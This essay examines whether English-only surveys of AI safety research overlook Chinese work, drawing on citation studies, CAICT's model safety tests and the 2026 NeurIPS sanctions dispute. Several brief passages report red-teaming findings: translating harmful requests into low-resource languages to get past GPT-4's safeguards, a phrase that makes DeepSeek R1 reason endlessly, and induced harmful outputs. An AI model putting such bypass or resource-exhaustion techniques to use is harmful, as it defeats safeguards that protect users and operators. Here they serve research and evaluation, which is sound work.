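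Arb Research kept 700 items out of either 3,300 or a little over 2,000, which is between 21% and 35%. If all 430 Chinese papers had been among the candidates and the editors had kept them at the same rate, the review would contain between 90 and 150 of them, or about 13% to 21% of the list. Given how the search worked, the editors probably did not see all 430, which would lower this estimate, and the difference in subjects would lower it further.

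An audit that found 120 Chinese papers would therefore give little reason to suspect neglect. If it found 30, or about 4%, strict selection in general could not explain the figure. The auditor would then need to find out how many of the missing papers were outside the review's scope and how many never reached the editors. Arb Research has released its candidate links, so the auditor could estimate how many never reached the editors by checking a sample of Concordia's papers against those links.

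### The AI Risk Repository

Unlike the Shallow Review, the AI Risk Repository has an explicit language rule. Slattery and colleagues also collected a different kind of document, frameworks that classify AI risks. Most technical safety papers would therefore not qualify in any language, and comparing the repository with Concordia's monthly counts would be meaningless.

Their first search shows how few documents get through a procedure of this kind. The team collected 17,288 records from databases, citations and an initial round of expert advice. It used ASReview, a program that learns from the reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. The reviewers read the titles and abstracts of 7,945 records and stopped when further reading seemed unlikely to turn up much, leaving 9,343 (54%) unread. They examined 91 documents in full and accepted 43.

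The ranking does not necessarily disadvantage English-language papers from China. The program ranks papers by the words in their titles and abstracts, so a Chinese framework that describes risks in familiar terms should rank about as high as a Western one. A framework with unusual vocabulary could end up in the unread half, which might happen more often to Chinese authors if they divide the subject differently. The published totals do not show whether this happened.

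Personal recommendations were much more productive than database searches. Slattery and colleagues found 13,171 records through database searches and accepted 21 documents from them, about one in 630. Between May 2024 and December 2025, experts and others suggested 122 more documents, and the team accepted 31, about one in four. A higher rate is to be expected, because people recommend documents they already believe are relevant. The repository's coverage of China therefore depends a good deal on whether the people who send in suggestions read Chinese work. The ten authors give addresses in the United States, Australia and Belgium, but they could have received suggestions from anywhere.

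The 74 documents accepted into the repository include 26 preprints and 15 reports, so a Chinese institute could get a framework included without publishing it in a journal. This makes the form of publication a smaller obstacle than in a review of journal articles, but the framework would still need an English version, and someone would need to find it.

Because of the language rule, the repository's percentages for neglected risks describe only frameworks available in English, though a reader could easily take them as a finding about the whole world. Slattery and colleagues found that only 7% of the frameworks (about five of 74) mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% (about two) mention the welfare of AI systems. They suggest that future frameworks may need to cover such subjects more fully. If the team had been able to add five Chinese-language frameworks that all dealt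 with interacting systems, the first figure would have risen to about 13%. This example is invented, and Chinese frameworks might neglect the same subjects.

### Peer-reviewed research and the International AI Safety Report

The date of the search for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* matters at least as much as its language. They finished searching in November 2023, before the great majority of the Chinese frontier safety papers that Concordia has counted existed. Concordia's dataset begins in April of that year, and at an average of 6 papers a month it would have contained about 42 by the end of October. Many of those were probably preprints that had not yet reached the two indexes the reviewers searched.

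The review could still include a fair number of papers from Chinese institutions, even if it contains hardly any from Concordia's dataset. Its search terms included words beginning with "robust", and Chinese laboratories had been publishing on robustness for years, often with smaller models that Concordia's rules exclude. Measuring the review's coverage would require checking the affiliations of its 383 papers and comparing them with those of the 2,783 records from which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh selected them. This would be a better test than the comparison with Concordia's figures, because the same search produced both sets of papers. It would show whether the reviewers discarded Chinese papers more often than others, but it would not account for papers that the search had missed.

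The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives China a more visible role than any of these. Chinese experts served on its panel, in its group of advisers and on its writing team, but their involvement is separate from which works the report cites.

The nationalities of the report's contributors could easily differ from the origins of the work it cites. A Chinese adviser may spend most of their effort correcting a passage on regulation, or recommend an American paper because it is the best evidence on the point. A writer in London may cite a Tsinghua benchmark because it is well known. An auditor would therefore have to code the reference list separately, with categories for government documents and company reports as well as papers. The auditor could then compare the share of Chinese papers with the share of Chinese official documents. No such count of the report's references appears to exist.

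### A survey led from China

An overview in English can also come from China. Researchers at Peking University led *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji and colleagues), with co-authors in Britain and the United States. It was posted in October 2023, the same month Concordia published its first report on the field. The survey divides the subject into *forward alignment*, training a system to behave as people intend, and *backward alignment*, checking whether it does and governing its use.

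The authors include people whom a Western team might not have thought to ask, such as Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia, which probably made Chinese research easier to notice. The survey may still not cover that research in proportion, because Chinese authors writing in English for an international audience may rely on the same well-known Western papers as everyone else. It is also partly out of date, since its first version came out before most of the growth in Concordia's counts.

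Western editors did notice this survey. *Methodology* lists 18 other reviews and maps of the field, including the survey's later journal version, *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*. The list omits Concordia's *State of AI Safety in China*, which had been available in English for two years and would have led the editors to the groups behind much of the Chinese work.

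## What do English-only searches leave out?

A document that exists only in Chinese is harder to reach than Concordia AI's reports. A Western overview can include it only if a database lists it, the search terms match it, the inclusion rules allow it, and someone on the team can read it.

### How a document drops out

If a Chinese computing journal publishes an article on whether chatbots give dangerous advice, a team searching Web of Science and Scopus will find it only if those indexes carry the journal. Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021) point out in *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* that these indexes leave out many journals in languages other than English. The team would have a better chance of finding the article in a Chinese database such as China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI).

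Medical research gives a measure of how much is lost at this point. *Assessment of Language and Indexing Biases Among Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2020) traced 470 published drug trials sponsored by researchers in mainland China, 102 of which had appeared only in Chinese. PubMed, the best-known English-language database of medical papers, listed 22 of the 102, and two other English-language databases listed 24 each.

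Searching only the Chinese database CNKI would also have missed many of the articles. It had 66 of the 102, mainly because it did not fully cover the journals of the Chinese Medical Association. Three other Chinese databases had nearly all 102 articles. Coverage of Chinese computing journals could be better or worse.

Even when an index includes a journal, a search finds only the records that contain its search terms. Many Chinese journals print an English title and abstract, which an English search can match. But *anquan* can be translated as either "safety" or "security", and an abstract about AI "security" will not match a search for words beginning with "safe". If there is no English abstract, the team has to search in Chinese and needs to know, for example, that "value alignment" is 价值对齐.

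An English-only rule, such as the one in the AI Risk Repository, then removes any Chinese-language work the search has found. A review may report how many documents it excluded for their language, but that number can be small even when the search missed many more. In the drug trials, a team that searched PubMed and accepted only articles in English would have recorded 22 Chinese-language articles as excluded and never seen the other 80. Dropping the rule would have recovered about a fifth of the total.

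Someone also has to read the remaining documents. Amano and colleagues recruited 38 native speakers to search conservation journals in 16 languages. They had planned to include Swedish and Dutch but found no native speakers willing to take part. In 2021 they advised caution with machine translation, because even a few serious errors could mislead a review. Translation software has improved a great deal since then, and reading is now probably the easiest of these obstacles to overcome, though the software only helps once someone has found the document.

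Much Chinese work on AI safety never appears in a journal index. Institutes post reports on their websites, standards bodies issue drafts and guidelines, and many organisations announce results in WeChat articles.

### What CAICT's tests found

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, released its first AI safety benchmark results in April 2024. It works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part. English readers have learned about many of its results through newsletters, especially Jeff Ding's.

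In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still active. SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks models, had last updated its safety benchmark in January 2024. The public page for Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES had not changed since December 2023. CAICT was releasing new results every quarter, and for the last quarter of 2024 it had tested sixteen models against various attack methods.

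Ding thought CAICT's tests were becoming narrower, though. The first set covered whether models sought power or showed hostility to humans, while the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only *hallucination*, a model's tendency to present false statements as fact. CAICT's governance report later that year seemed to fit this pattern. The only benchmark results Ding found in the part he had read were again about hallucination, and all fifteen models had hallucination rates above 10%, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

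CAICT had also been testing models that write computer code, and it published the results in a research report in November 2025. Ding translated the report and corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. He had missed this major part of the benchmark even though he reads Chinese and had followed the benchmark since its launch. An overview team that hired a translator but had nobody following CAICT would probably miss more.

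In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high on its own four-level scale. An English-only search for safety tests of Chinese models could easily have missed these results, although the models are among the most widely used in the world.

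The same report describes a test of DeepSeek's R1 model that CAICT ran with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the test 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. Checking only the final answers could miss this material, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk.

Ding also reports that when researchers at Peking University gave R1 the Chinese phrase for "the distance between two paths in a tree", it kept reasoning without stopping. Random garbled characters could have the same effect. An attacker might use such prompts to tie up a company's computers. Ding pointed readers to an account of this on a Chinese cybersecurity platform, another kind of outlet that scholarly indexes do not cover.

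Some of CAICT's findings are unusable even in translation, because CAICT publishes most results without naming the models. One sentence in the November report states that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to induce such content. The rate therefore tripled, but the sentence doesn't give the starting rate, so even readers of the original Chinese can't tell whether it rose from 1% to 3% or, much more worryingly, from 20% to 60%.

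Information seems to travel more easily from the West to China than the other way. CAICT's governance report cites a German research centre's paper on jailbreaks, an international list of security weaknesses in language models, and Stanford University's AI Index. Ding concludes that Chinese scholars and policymakers follow foreign work on AI governance closely. Few Western overviews reflect similar knowledge of CAICT's reports.

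CAICT invited companies to register for another round of tests in June and July 2026, covering smartphones and AI agents as well as coding models. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. The November 2025 report would therefore be an old source for an overview published at the end of 2026.

### Barriers to publishing and attending

Some overviews accept only peer-reviewed work, so they would exclude CAICT's reports even if they were written in English. There can be good reasons for this rule. Amano and colleagues left out reports and theses so that they could compare their findings with a database of peer-reviewed studies in English. In AI safety, however, the rule excludes many of the documents in which Chinese state bodies describe their tests.

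The Shallow Review accepts much less formal work, but the forums it draws on are in English.

Researchers who write in English also need access to the places where the field publishes, and that access can quickly come into doubt, as a dispute over the machine learning conference NeurIPS showed in March 2026. The foundation that runs the conference is based in California and must comply with American sanctions. On 23 March it released an author handbook that linked to a US Treasury search tool, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The tool covered many more organisations than the foundation was legally required to exclude.

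NeurIPS had previously barred only those on the list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the US government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. The new wording would have excluded Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for technology professionals, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. NeurIPS reversed its policy soon afterwards, Baptista reported for Reuters that day. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its legal team and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations.

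The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, still excludes anyone on the narrower list and anyone the foundation reasonably believes is affiliated with them. The foundation says peer review, editing and publishing count as services, which American law forbids it to provide to people on that list. Institutions that are only on other American lists may submit papers.

CAST did not withdraw its measures after the apology. CAST's *Statement* (2026) also announced that papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for CAST-funded projects. However, CAST added that it still recognised the papers' academic influence, provided that the relevant Chinese societies had evaluated them fairly.

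The dispute may have affected researchers who never apply to CAST. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process at earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look politically incorrect and damage their careers. Another researcher was still undecided. Both spoke anonymously in April, before the May deadline, so their accounts are evidence of anxiety but not of how many papers Chinese institutions withheld. By one analysis, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, so a large boycott should be visible in the 2026 figures for accepted papers.

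Chinese researchers still take part in NeurIPS. The programme for December 2026 includes a talk in Sydney by Liu Tie-Yan, the founding president of Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. According to a Chinese-language NetEase article, *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he is the first person employed by a university or research institute in mainland China to give an invited talk at the main venue. His talk is about how AI systems can learn from industrial experience. We cannot infer from one invitation whether other Chinese researchers stayed away.

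The effect on overviews would depend on what the researchers did instead. If they posted the same paper online in English, it would still turn up in a search of preprints, but not in a count of NeurIPS papers. If they moved to a Chinese-language journal, their work would be harder to find because of the obstacles of indexing and translation. CAST is redirecting its NeurIPS money partly to Chinese conferences, and Chinese scientific bodies have asked the organisers of such conferences how to make them more competitive. If these conferences do become more competitive, Western teams will have to watch more venues.

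Some researchers also have difficulty travelling to conferences. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because American visas are so hard for him to get. The 2026 conference has its main site in Australia and smaller ones in Paris and Atlanta, which may help some people in his position. Researchers who can't attend can still publish in the proceedings, but they have less chance of meeting the people who compile overviews or recommend papers to include.

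Sanctions have also threatened to restrict journals' editing. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers by researchers in countries under trade embargoes. The decision let the journals of a large American engineering society keep reviewing and editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

### Do language rules change a review's conclusions?

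Other sciences have studied this question for longer. In *Language bias in randomised controlled trials published in English and German*, Egger, Zellweger-Zähner and colleagues (1997) looked for researchers who had published one clinical trial in German and another in English at about the same time. This design compares trials by the same author, so differences between authors cannot explain the result. The team found 62 pairs and excluded 19 as duplicate publications and three for lacking the necessary statistics, which left 40.

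Among the English articles, 62% reported a statistically significant difference between the treatment and control groups, compared with 35% of the German ones, so a reader who knew only English would have seen a disproportionate share of significant results. The articles were of similar quality in both languages. Significant results had 3.75 times the odds of appearing in English, although with so few pairs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.25 to 11.3.

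Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern in China, where 85% of the trials with positive results appeared in English, compared with 62% of those with negative results. They suggest that Chinese researchers have strong career reasons to publish in English, and that English-language journals are more likely to accept trials with positive results.

Later medical studies mostly found that limiting reviews to English had little effect on their conclusions. In *Excluding non-English publications from evidence-syntheses did not change conclusions*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues removed the non-English publications from 59 randomly chosen reviews that had no language restrictions, and found that the conclusions still held. *Chinese journals*, a guide for epidemiologists, cites an older study of 36 reviews in which including the excluded languages would have changed one conclusion.

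The Chinese trials help to explain how a clear bias can have a small effect. Using Jia and colleagues' counts, the share of trials with a positive result depends as follows on where a reviewer looks:

| Trials the reviewer sees | Positive | Total | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published trials with a known result | 323 | 468 | 69% |
| Those in English-language databases, in either language | 285 | 393 | 73% |
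| Those published in English | 276 | 366 | 75% |

A reviewer who reads only English sees 75% instead of 69%. The difference is a real distortion, but it won't often make a useless drug seem to work, because most of the trials are in English.

Jia and colleagues point out that the reassuring studies usually start from reviews whose teams searched only English-language databases. Removing the Chinese articles from those databases (middle row) moves the share from 73% to 75%, less than half of the full shift. The studies tested what happens when a team discards foreign-language work it has already found, and could not measure the effect of work the team never saw.

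The table may understate how much Chinese work is missing, because it covers only registered trials. In an unpublished estimate, Jia and some of the same colleagues found that up to 44,000 Chinese trials were published in Chinese in 2016, and fewer than 1,000 in English. Many of the Chinese-language trials are probably small or poorly done, and a good review might reject them after reading them.

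Complementary medicine is an exception to the finding that excluding non-English studies has little effect. *Chinese journals* reports that leaving out these studies made complementary treatments look less protective than they were. Jia and colleagues note that the standard handbook for medical reviews recommended searching Chinese databases only for reviews of Chinese herbal medicine. Excluding a language is likely to distort a review most when much of the work on the subject is in that language.

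Amano and colleagues instead asked how many places and species in conservation research a reader of English would know nothing about. Native speakers went through 419,679 non-English papers in 326 journals by hand, looking for studies that tested measures to protect wildlife. They found 1,234, about one for every 340 papers. An existing database held 4,412 studies in English that met the same criteria.

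The team then divided the world map into squares of two degrees of latitude and longitude. The English studies covered 952 squares. The non-English studies covered 353, including 238 that had no English study, which extended the coverage by 25%. They also increased the number of species with any evidence by 32% for birds, 9% for mammals and 5% for amphibians.

In 10 of the 16 non-English languages, studies were significantly more likely than comparable English ones to use less reliable designs, such as measuring a population without a control group. Amano and colleagues still advise against discarding such studies, since a weak study of a rare species may be the only one available.

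An AI safety overview is more like this map than a medical review. The Shallow Review describes who is doing what, rather than averaging the results of several hundred papers to decide whether a treatment works. A missing document can therefore leave a gap where a reader expects an entry, so the reassurance from medicine is of limited use here.

But the conservation figures probably overstate the share of technical AI safety papers that English-only searches miss. *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland, 2016) found that 35.6% of 75,513 conservation documents published in 2014 were in languages other than English. Conservation depends heavily on local knowledge, and practitioners often write for people in their own country. A method for making a language model refuse dangerous requests is much less tied to a place than a method for protecting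 an owl, and Chinese laboratories already publish a lot of such work in English.

National standards, tests of Chinese products and accounts of what regulators expect are more specific to China than research on training methods is, and Chinese bodies most often publish them in Chinese. An English-only rule may therefore do little harm to a survey of training methods but considerably weaken one of how governments test models.

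Egger and colleagues' result may not apply to AI safety. If it did, the most striking findings would tend to appear in English while routine or disappointing ones stayed in Chinese, but CAICT's ratings of two models as high-risk appeared in Chinese. That is only one case, though, and a state institute has different reasons to publish from a university researcher who needs a paper at a famous conference.

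### Papers in English about models in other languages

The language a paper is written in is easy to confuse with the language used to test the model, but the two can differ, as they do with the FLAMES benchmark. An overview can therefore cover tests in dozens of languages while accepting papers written in only one.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) is an overview based on an English-only search. Low-resource languages are those with relatively little text and other data for training AI systems. The team used automatic filters, a language model and their own reading to select 50 papers from about 1,500 records, excluding research that dealt only with English. Their search terms included the names of Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, but the terms were in English, and the team acknowledges that the review is limited to studies written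 in English.

The papers show why the language of a test matters. In 2023, Yong and two colleagues translated harmful requests into low-resource languages and got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then a leading model, 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates do not describe current models. More recently, Isa Inuwa-Dutse found that an open model from OpenAI, when responding in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as if they were safe.

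Lemofouet and colleagues also found that researchers often build tests by translating English questions. This can change what a question means, and it misses dangers that nobody would think to ask about in English. Some teams have written local material instead. Qorgau, for example, tests models in Kazakh and Russian, and other benchmarks cover Indonesian, the languages of India, and Singlish, Singapore's everyday English-based speech. African languages have fewer benchmarks than the languages of other regions.

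An English search can find all of this work. The review cannot show what researchers have published in Japanese, Korean, French, Spanish or Russian, and its authors accept that it may underrepresent local publications. Omitting French could matter more than omitting Hausa, because universities in much of West and Central Africa teach in French, including in Cameroon, where several of the review's authors work. A safety study written in French could meet all the review's other criteria and still be excluded because of its language.

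To find such work, a team would need to look beyond the large international indexes. Amano and colleagues recommend J-STAGE for papers in Japanese, KoreaScience for Korean, and SciELO for Spanish and Portuguese. They found that the yearly number of relevant conservation studies per journal was rising in French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian and simplified Chinese, and that it showed no significant decline in any of the twelve languages they could assess. Non-English publishing in AI safety could follow a different trend, since machine learning researchers have stronger reasons to publish in English, but a search limited to English cannot show whether it does.

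## Do Western researchers cite Chinese papers that are written in English?

Many Chinese safety papers are already in English, so translation will not help Western readers find them. Following citations will not help either if Western researchers rarely cite these papers. The main studies of who cites whom cover AI, chemistry or science as a whole, so they can only suggest what to expect in AI safety.

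### Citations at NeurIPS

Zhao and Gu started with the 9,460 NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021. They looked up the institutions of each paper's authors and of the authors it cited, and sorted the papers into American, Chinese and European. They removed the labs of multinational companies, whose records rarely give a local office, and papers with authors in more than one region. This left 1,792 papers.

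Chinese papers made up 34% of this dataset but only 9% of the works that American papers cited. American papers made up 60% of the dataset and 34% of the works that Chinese papers cited. Dividing each share of citations by the matching share of the dataset gives the representation ratios:

| Citing papers | Cited papers | Share of citations | Share of dataset | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Chinese | 9% | 34% | 0.26 |
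| American | American | 41% | 60% | 0.68 |
| Chinese | American | 34% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 21% | 34% | 0.62 |

All four ratios are below 1, even where researchers cite work from their own country. American and Chinese work together accounts for only about half of each group's citations. The rest are presumably to work from Europe or other countries, or to papers whose origin the database did not give. The ratios are therefore more useful when compared with each other than with 1. Relative to the dataset, American papers cited American work 2.6 times as heavily as Chinese work, while Chinese papers cited the two almost equally.

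The ratio of 0.26 is probably too low. Researchers often cite papers from several years earlier, when China published less, so Chinese work made up less than 34% of what they could have cited. If the share was 20%, for example, the ratio would be 0.45.

For every Chinese work they cited, American papers cited 4.6 American works and Chinese papers cited 1.6. If both groups had drawn on the same literature without national preference, the two ratios would be equal, whatever China's share of that literature. They are far apart, so the two communities were separate. But this comparison can't show whether the Americans cited too few Chinese papers or the Chinese cited too many.

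The missing data are harder to deal with. Zhao and Gu took their institutional data from AMiner, a Chinese company's database, and had to discard 43% of the papers because AMiner listed none of the authors. This probably left Chinese papers overrepresented in the dataset, since Chinese institutions accounted for only 13.6% of NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5% in 2021. If AMiner's coverage of the cited works also favoured Chinese authors, the two errors would partly cancel out.

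A larger study of a neighbouring field found a similar pattern. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) mapped citations among some 70,000 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. In each of the ten countries that published most, researchers cited their own country's work more than any other's. All ten also cited American, British, German and Canadian papers heavily. China was among the ten, but the other nine did not cite its papers as heavily. Gaps between countries remained when the team compared papers from the same venue or subfield.

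Both studies end in 2021 or early 2022, before Concordia AI's dataset of Chinese frontier safety papers begins.

### Larger studies from 2026

A country's papers may attract few citations because they are less useful to everyone, or because particular countries overlook them. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, tried to separate the two. They used 39.35 million publications from 2000 to 2022 and modelled the citations that papers in one city give to papers in another:

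expected citations = *α* × *f*(*t*) × *n*₁ × *n*₂ × *θ* × *C* ÷ *d*^*β*

*n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of publications in the citing and cited cities, *d* is the distance between them, and *f*(*t*) describes how citations rise and fall as a paper ages. *θ* is the cited city's general power to attract citations, which covers quality and reputation. *C* is the citing country's preference for the cited country, which is what remains after the other factors are accounted for. The constants *α* and *β* set the overall level and the effect of distance.

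Other countries' preference for citing Chinese work rose over the period but stayed negative, while their preference for citing American work was strongly positive. The United States showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese research, while China had a far greater tendency to cite American research. Wu and colleagues found this imbalance across disciplines. From about 2010, other countries came to favour China over the United States as a partner for joint papers, so the imbalance was not due to a general reluctance to work with Chinese scientists.

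If every country cited Chinese work less by the same proportion, a low *θ* for all Chinese cities would fit the data as well as a low *C*, and the choice between them would depend only on the model's assumptions. Differences between citing countries are more reliable. The study covers only journal articles, so it leaves out conferences such as NeurIPS, where much machine learning research appears.

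For AI in particular, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, collected almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and another 1.2 million papers that cite them. For each year they generated 500 random versions of the network of citations between countries. Each version kept, on average, every country's number of partners and its total citations. They then measured how far the real number of citations between two countries lay from the random average:

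*z* = (observed − expected) ÷ standard deviation

Since 2008, the United States and China have exchanged more AI citations than any other two countries, and the number has kept growing. But the expected number has grown faster because both countries publish so much, so *z* has fallen further below zero. Looking only at the raw count would give the misleading impression that the two communities are coming together.

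Gallo and colleagues added up the citations in both directions, so their result does not show which side cites the other too little. They also found that, on collaboration and citation taken together, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and further from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands and Canada moved closer to both. An overview team that follows citations from French papers may therefore find more Chinese work than one that follows citations from British papers.

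### How strongly does China cite itself?

The separation at NeurIPS could come partly from Chinese researchers' preference for Chinese papers. More than half of the citations to Chinese papers come from China, the highest domestic share of any major country. But researchers in a country that publishes more will cite domestic papers more often even if they choose papers at random, because more of the available papers are domestic.

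*China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* separates a preference for citing domestic papers from the effect of China's output by reshuffling a network of about 45 million publications from 1980 to 2025. The reshuffling swaps citations at random but preserves the number of references in each paper, the number of citations each paper received, and the publication years at both ends of each citation. For example, a 2015 paper from Shanghai that cited a 2010 paper from Nanjing might now cite a 2010 paper from Boston. The average share of domestic citations after ten rounds is the share expected from China's output alone. Dividing the real share by the expected one gives a measure of preference.

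China's ratio has fallen steadily for about fifteen years, though it is still above 1. The ratios for the United States, India, Britain and Germany have stayed about the same. The growth in China's domestic citations therefore comes largely from its growing output. However, the reshuffling ignores subject, so it can link a chemistry paper to one in medicine. A country that dominates a few fields will look biased even if its researchers are only citing the most relevant work.

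In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that China has by far the largest home bias of any major country and that this bias is rising. Using citations to 461 leading journals from 2000 to 2021, they subtracted each country's share of world publications from its share of home citations, and got 42.3 percentage points for China and 15.9 for the United States.

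Part of the disagreement over whether home bias is growing comes from measuring it as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose China's share of the literature rises from 5% to 20%, and the domestic share of its citations rises from 20% to 50%. Both calculations are correct, but home bias grows if measured by the difference between the two shares, which doubles from 15 points to 30, and shrinks if measured by their ratio, which falls from 4 to 2.5.

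The same choice changes the ranking of countries. When converted to ratios, the figures in *Paper tiger?* are about 3.8 for China, 1.8 for the United States, 7 for India and 15 for Iran. China is then no longer the extreme case, but it is still well above the United States, so the method of calculation does not explain the whole disagreement. The two teams also used different sets of journals, and Qiu and colleagues did not control for the age of cited papers in the same way.

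### Why are Chinese papers cited less?

The most careful test of the possible reasons comes from chemistry, where China is a leading producer of research. *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) first compared all chemistry papers from 2000 to 2018 and found that Chinese papers received 48% fewer American citations than papers from other countries outside the United States.

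They then matched 6,905 papers by leading chemists in China with 9,287 by leading chemists elsewhere, again excluding the United States. The matched papers came from the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and of citations from outside America. For each paper, the team used an algorithm to find later American papers on closely related subjects, which might reasonably have cited it. On average, 3.2% of those American papers cited it. Chinese papers were 0.9 percentage points less likely to be cited, a gap equal to 28% of that average.

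Chinese papers were still cited less than other papers of equal quality, so differences in quality do not fully explain the gap. However, the team had to measure quality by citations from the rest of the world. If researchers there also overlook Chinese work, a Chinese paper with the same number of citations as a Swiss one is probably better, and the American shortfall is larger than 28%.

Evidence about the quality of Chinese AI research is weaker. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, found that China produced nearly 36% of AI publications in 2025 and had recently held the largest share of highly cited ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese AI research is generally too weak to cite. But Hung warns that citations measure influence, which depends on the size of a field and the visibility of its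 researchers as well as on quality.

Domestic citation can also make Chinese work look more influential than it is abroad. In *Paper tiger?*, China fell from second to fourth place in total citations once the team discounted its excess home citations. But inflated totals don't fully explain the American shortfall in chemistry, which remained when the team left home citations out of the comparison.

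*Recency* explains a good deal of the raw gap, because many Chinese papers are new and have had less time to collect citations. Comparing papers from the same year cut the chemistry gap from 48% to 34%. But recency doesn't explain the whole gap, since the matched papers still showed one, and the gap showed no clear trend between 2000 and 2018.

The chemistry study also controlled for topic by counting only American papers on related subjects. Topic may matter more in machine learning. Zhao and Gu give the example of software that tracks people in video, an active subject in China that many North American researchers avoid because of concerns about the misuse of biometric data. But they also describe deep forests, a general-purpose learning method from Nanjing University that raises no such concern. The paper introducing it had more than 600 citations, and a difference in interests can't easily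 explain why most of them were Chinese.

If personal networks explain the citation gap, Chinese researchers with American connections should be cited more. Training in the United States cut the gap in chemistry by more than half, though this estimate is statistically weak. American authors with Chinese names did not clearly under-cite Chinese papers, which suggests that they hear about work their colleagues miss. Qiu and colleagues think lack of awareness is the explanation that best fits their results.

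Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 researchers who moved to another country, and their data give this explanation less support. The researchers' joint papers shifted strongly towards the new country, but citation patterns changed only slightly. Contacts made during training may matter more than those made later, or the chemistry result may not hold in other fields.

*Distrust* is the hardest explanation to test, because it can have several targets. Hostility to Chinese people should also reduce citations to researchers with Chinese names who work elsewhere, but the 40 such chemists in the sample, many in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, had no citation shortfall. Fear of misconduct should reduce citations most in subfields where journals have retracted papers, but the additional effect there was small and could have been due to chance. The team could not rule out hostility to Chinese institutions,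 because the sample included no foreign chemists working in China.

There are signs of prejudice in machine learning too. Zhao and Gu report that a prominent professor publicly advised students to avoid talks by Chinese authors, saying the talks would be poor or hard to follow. One professor's advice is weak evidence of how common the attitude is.

Researchers' choice of AI models offers some indirect evidence. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models at broadly similar rates in the titles and abstracts of preprints. American patents almost never mentioned these models, which Jin and colleagues attribute to legal review and caution about what companies disclose.

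*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) examined papers that rely on only one family of language models. In 2026, after adjustment for other differences, 37.1% of such papers with a Chinese affiliation used Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, compared with 9.2% of those with no link to China. However, among papers that compared several families, 62% included Alibaba's Qwen. Western researchers are evidently willing to work with Chinese technology, though they are less likely than Chinese researchers to choose it as their only tool. Cost, access and language could all produce that difference without any distrust. A popular free model is also much easier to notice than one safety paper among thousands.

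The chemistry data, then, are evidence against several simple explanations and suggest a lack of awareness instead. Nobody has run an equivalent test on AI safety papers. Researchers in that field could learn about papers differently, because authors post them online before publication and discuss them on forums and social media, some of which are hard to reach from China.

### Chinese readers of Western safety work

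Western writing on AI safety has a substantial audience in China. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 articles and posts from mainland China about four essays on advanced AI. The essays include *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to build superintelligence, and *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. These two drew more than 20 Chinese articles each and probably more than a million readers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, about how states might deter one another, drew only six articles.

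Much of the coverage consisted of summaries and translations on technology and finance sites and on WeChat. In 85% of cases the writer took no position on the essay. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the Chinese pieces mentioned it. One financial news provider published a nearly full translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The fellow thought such cuts were more likely to be choices by writers and editors than the result of state instructions.

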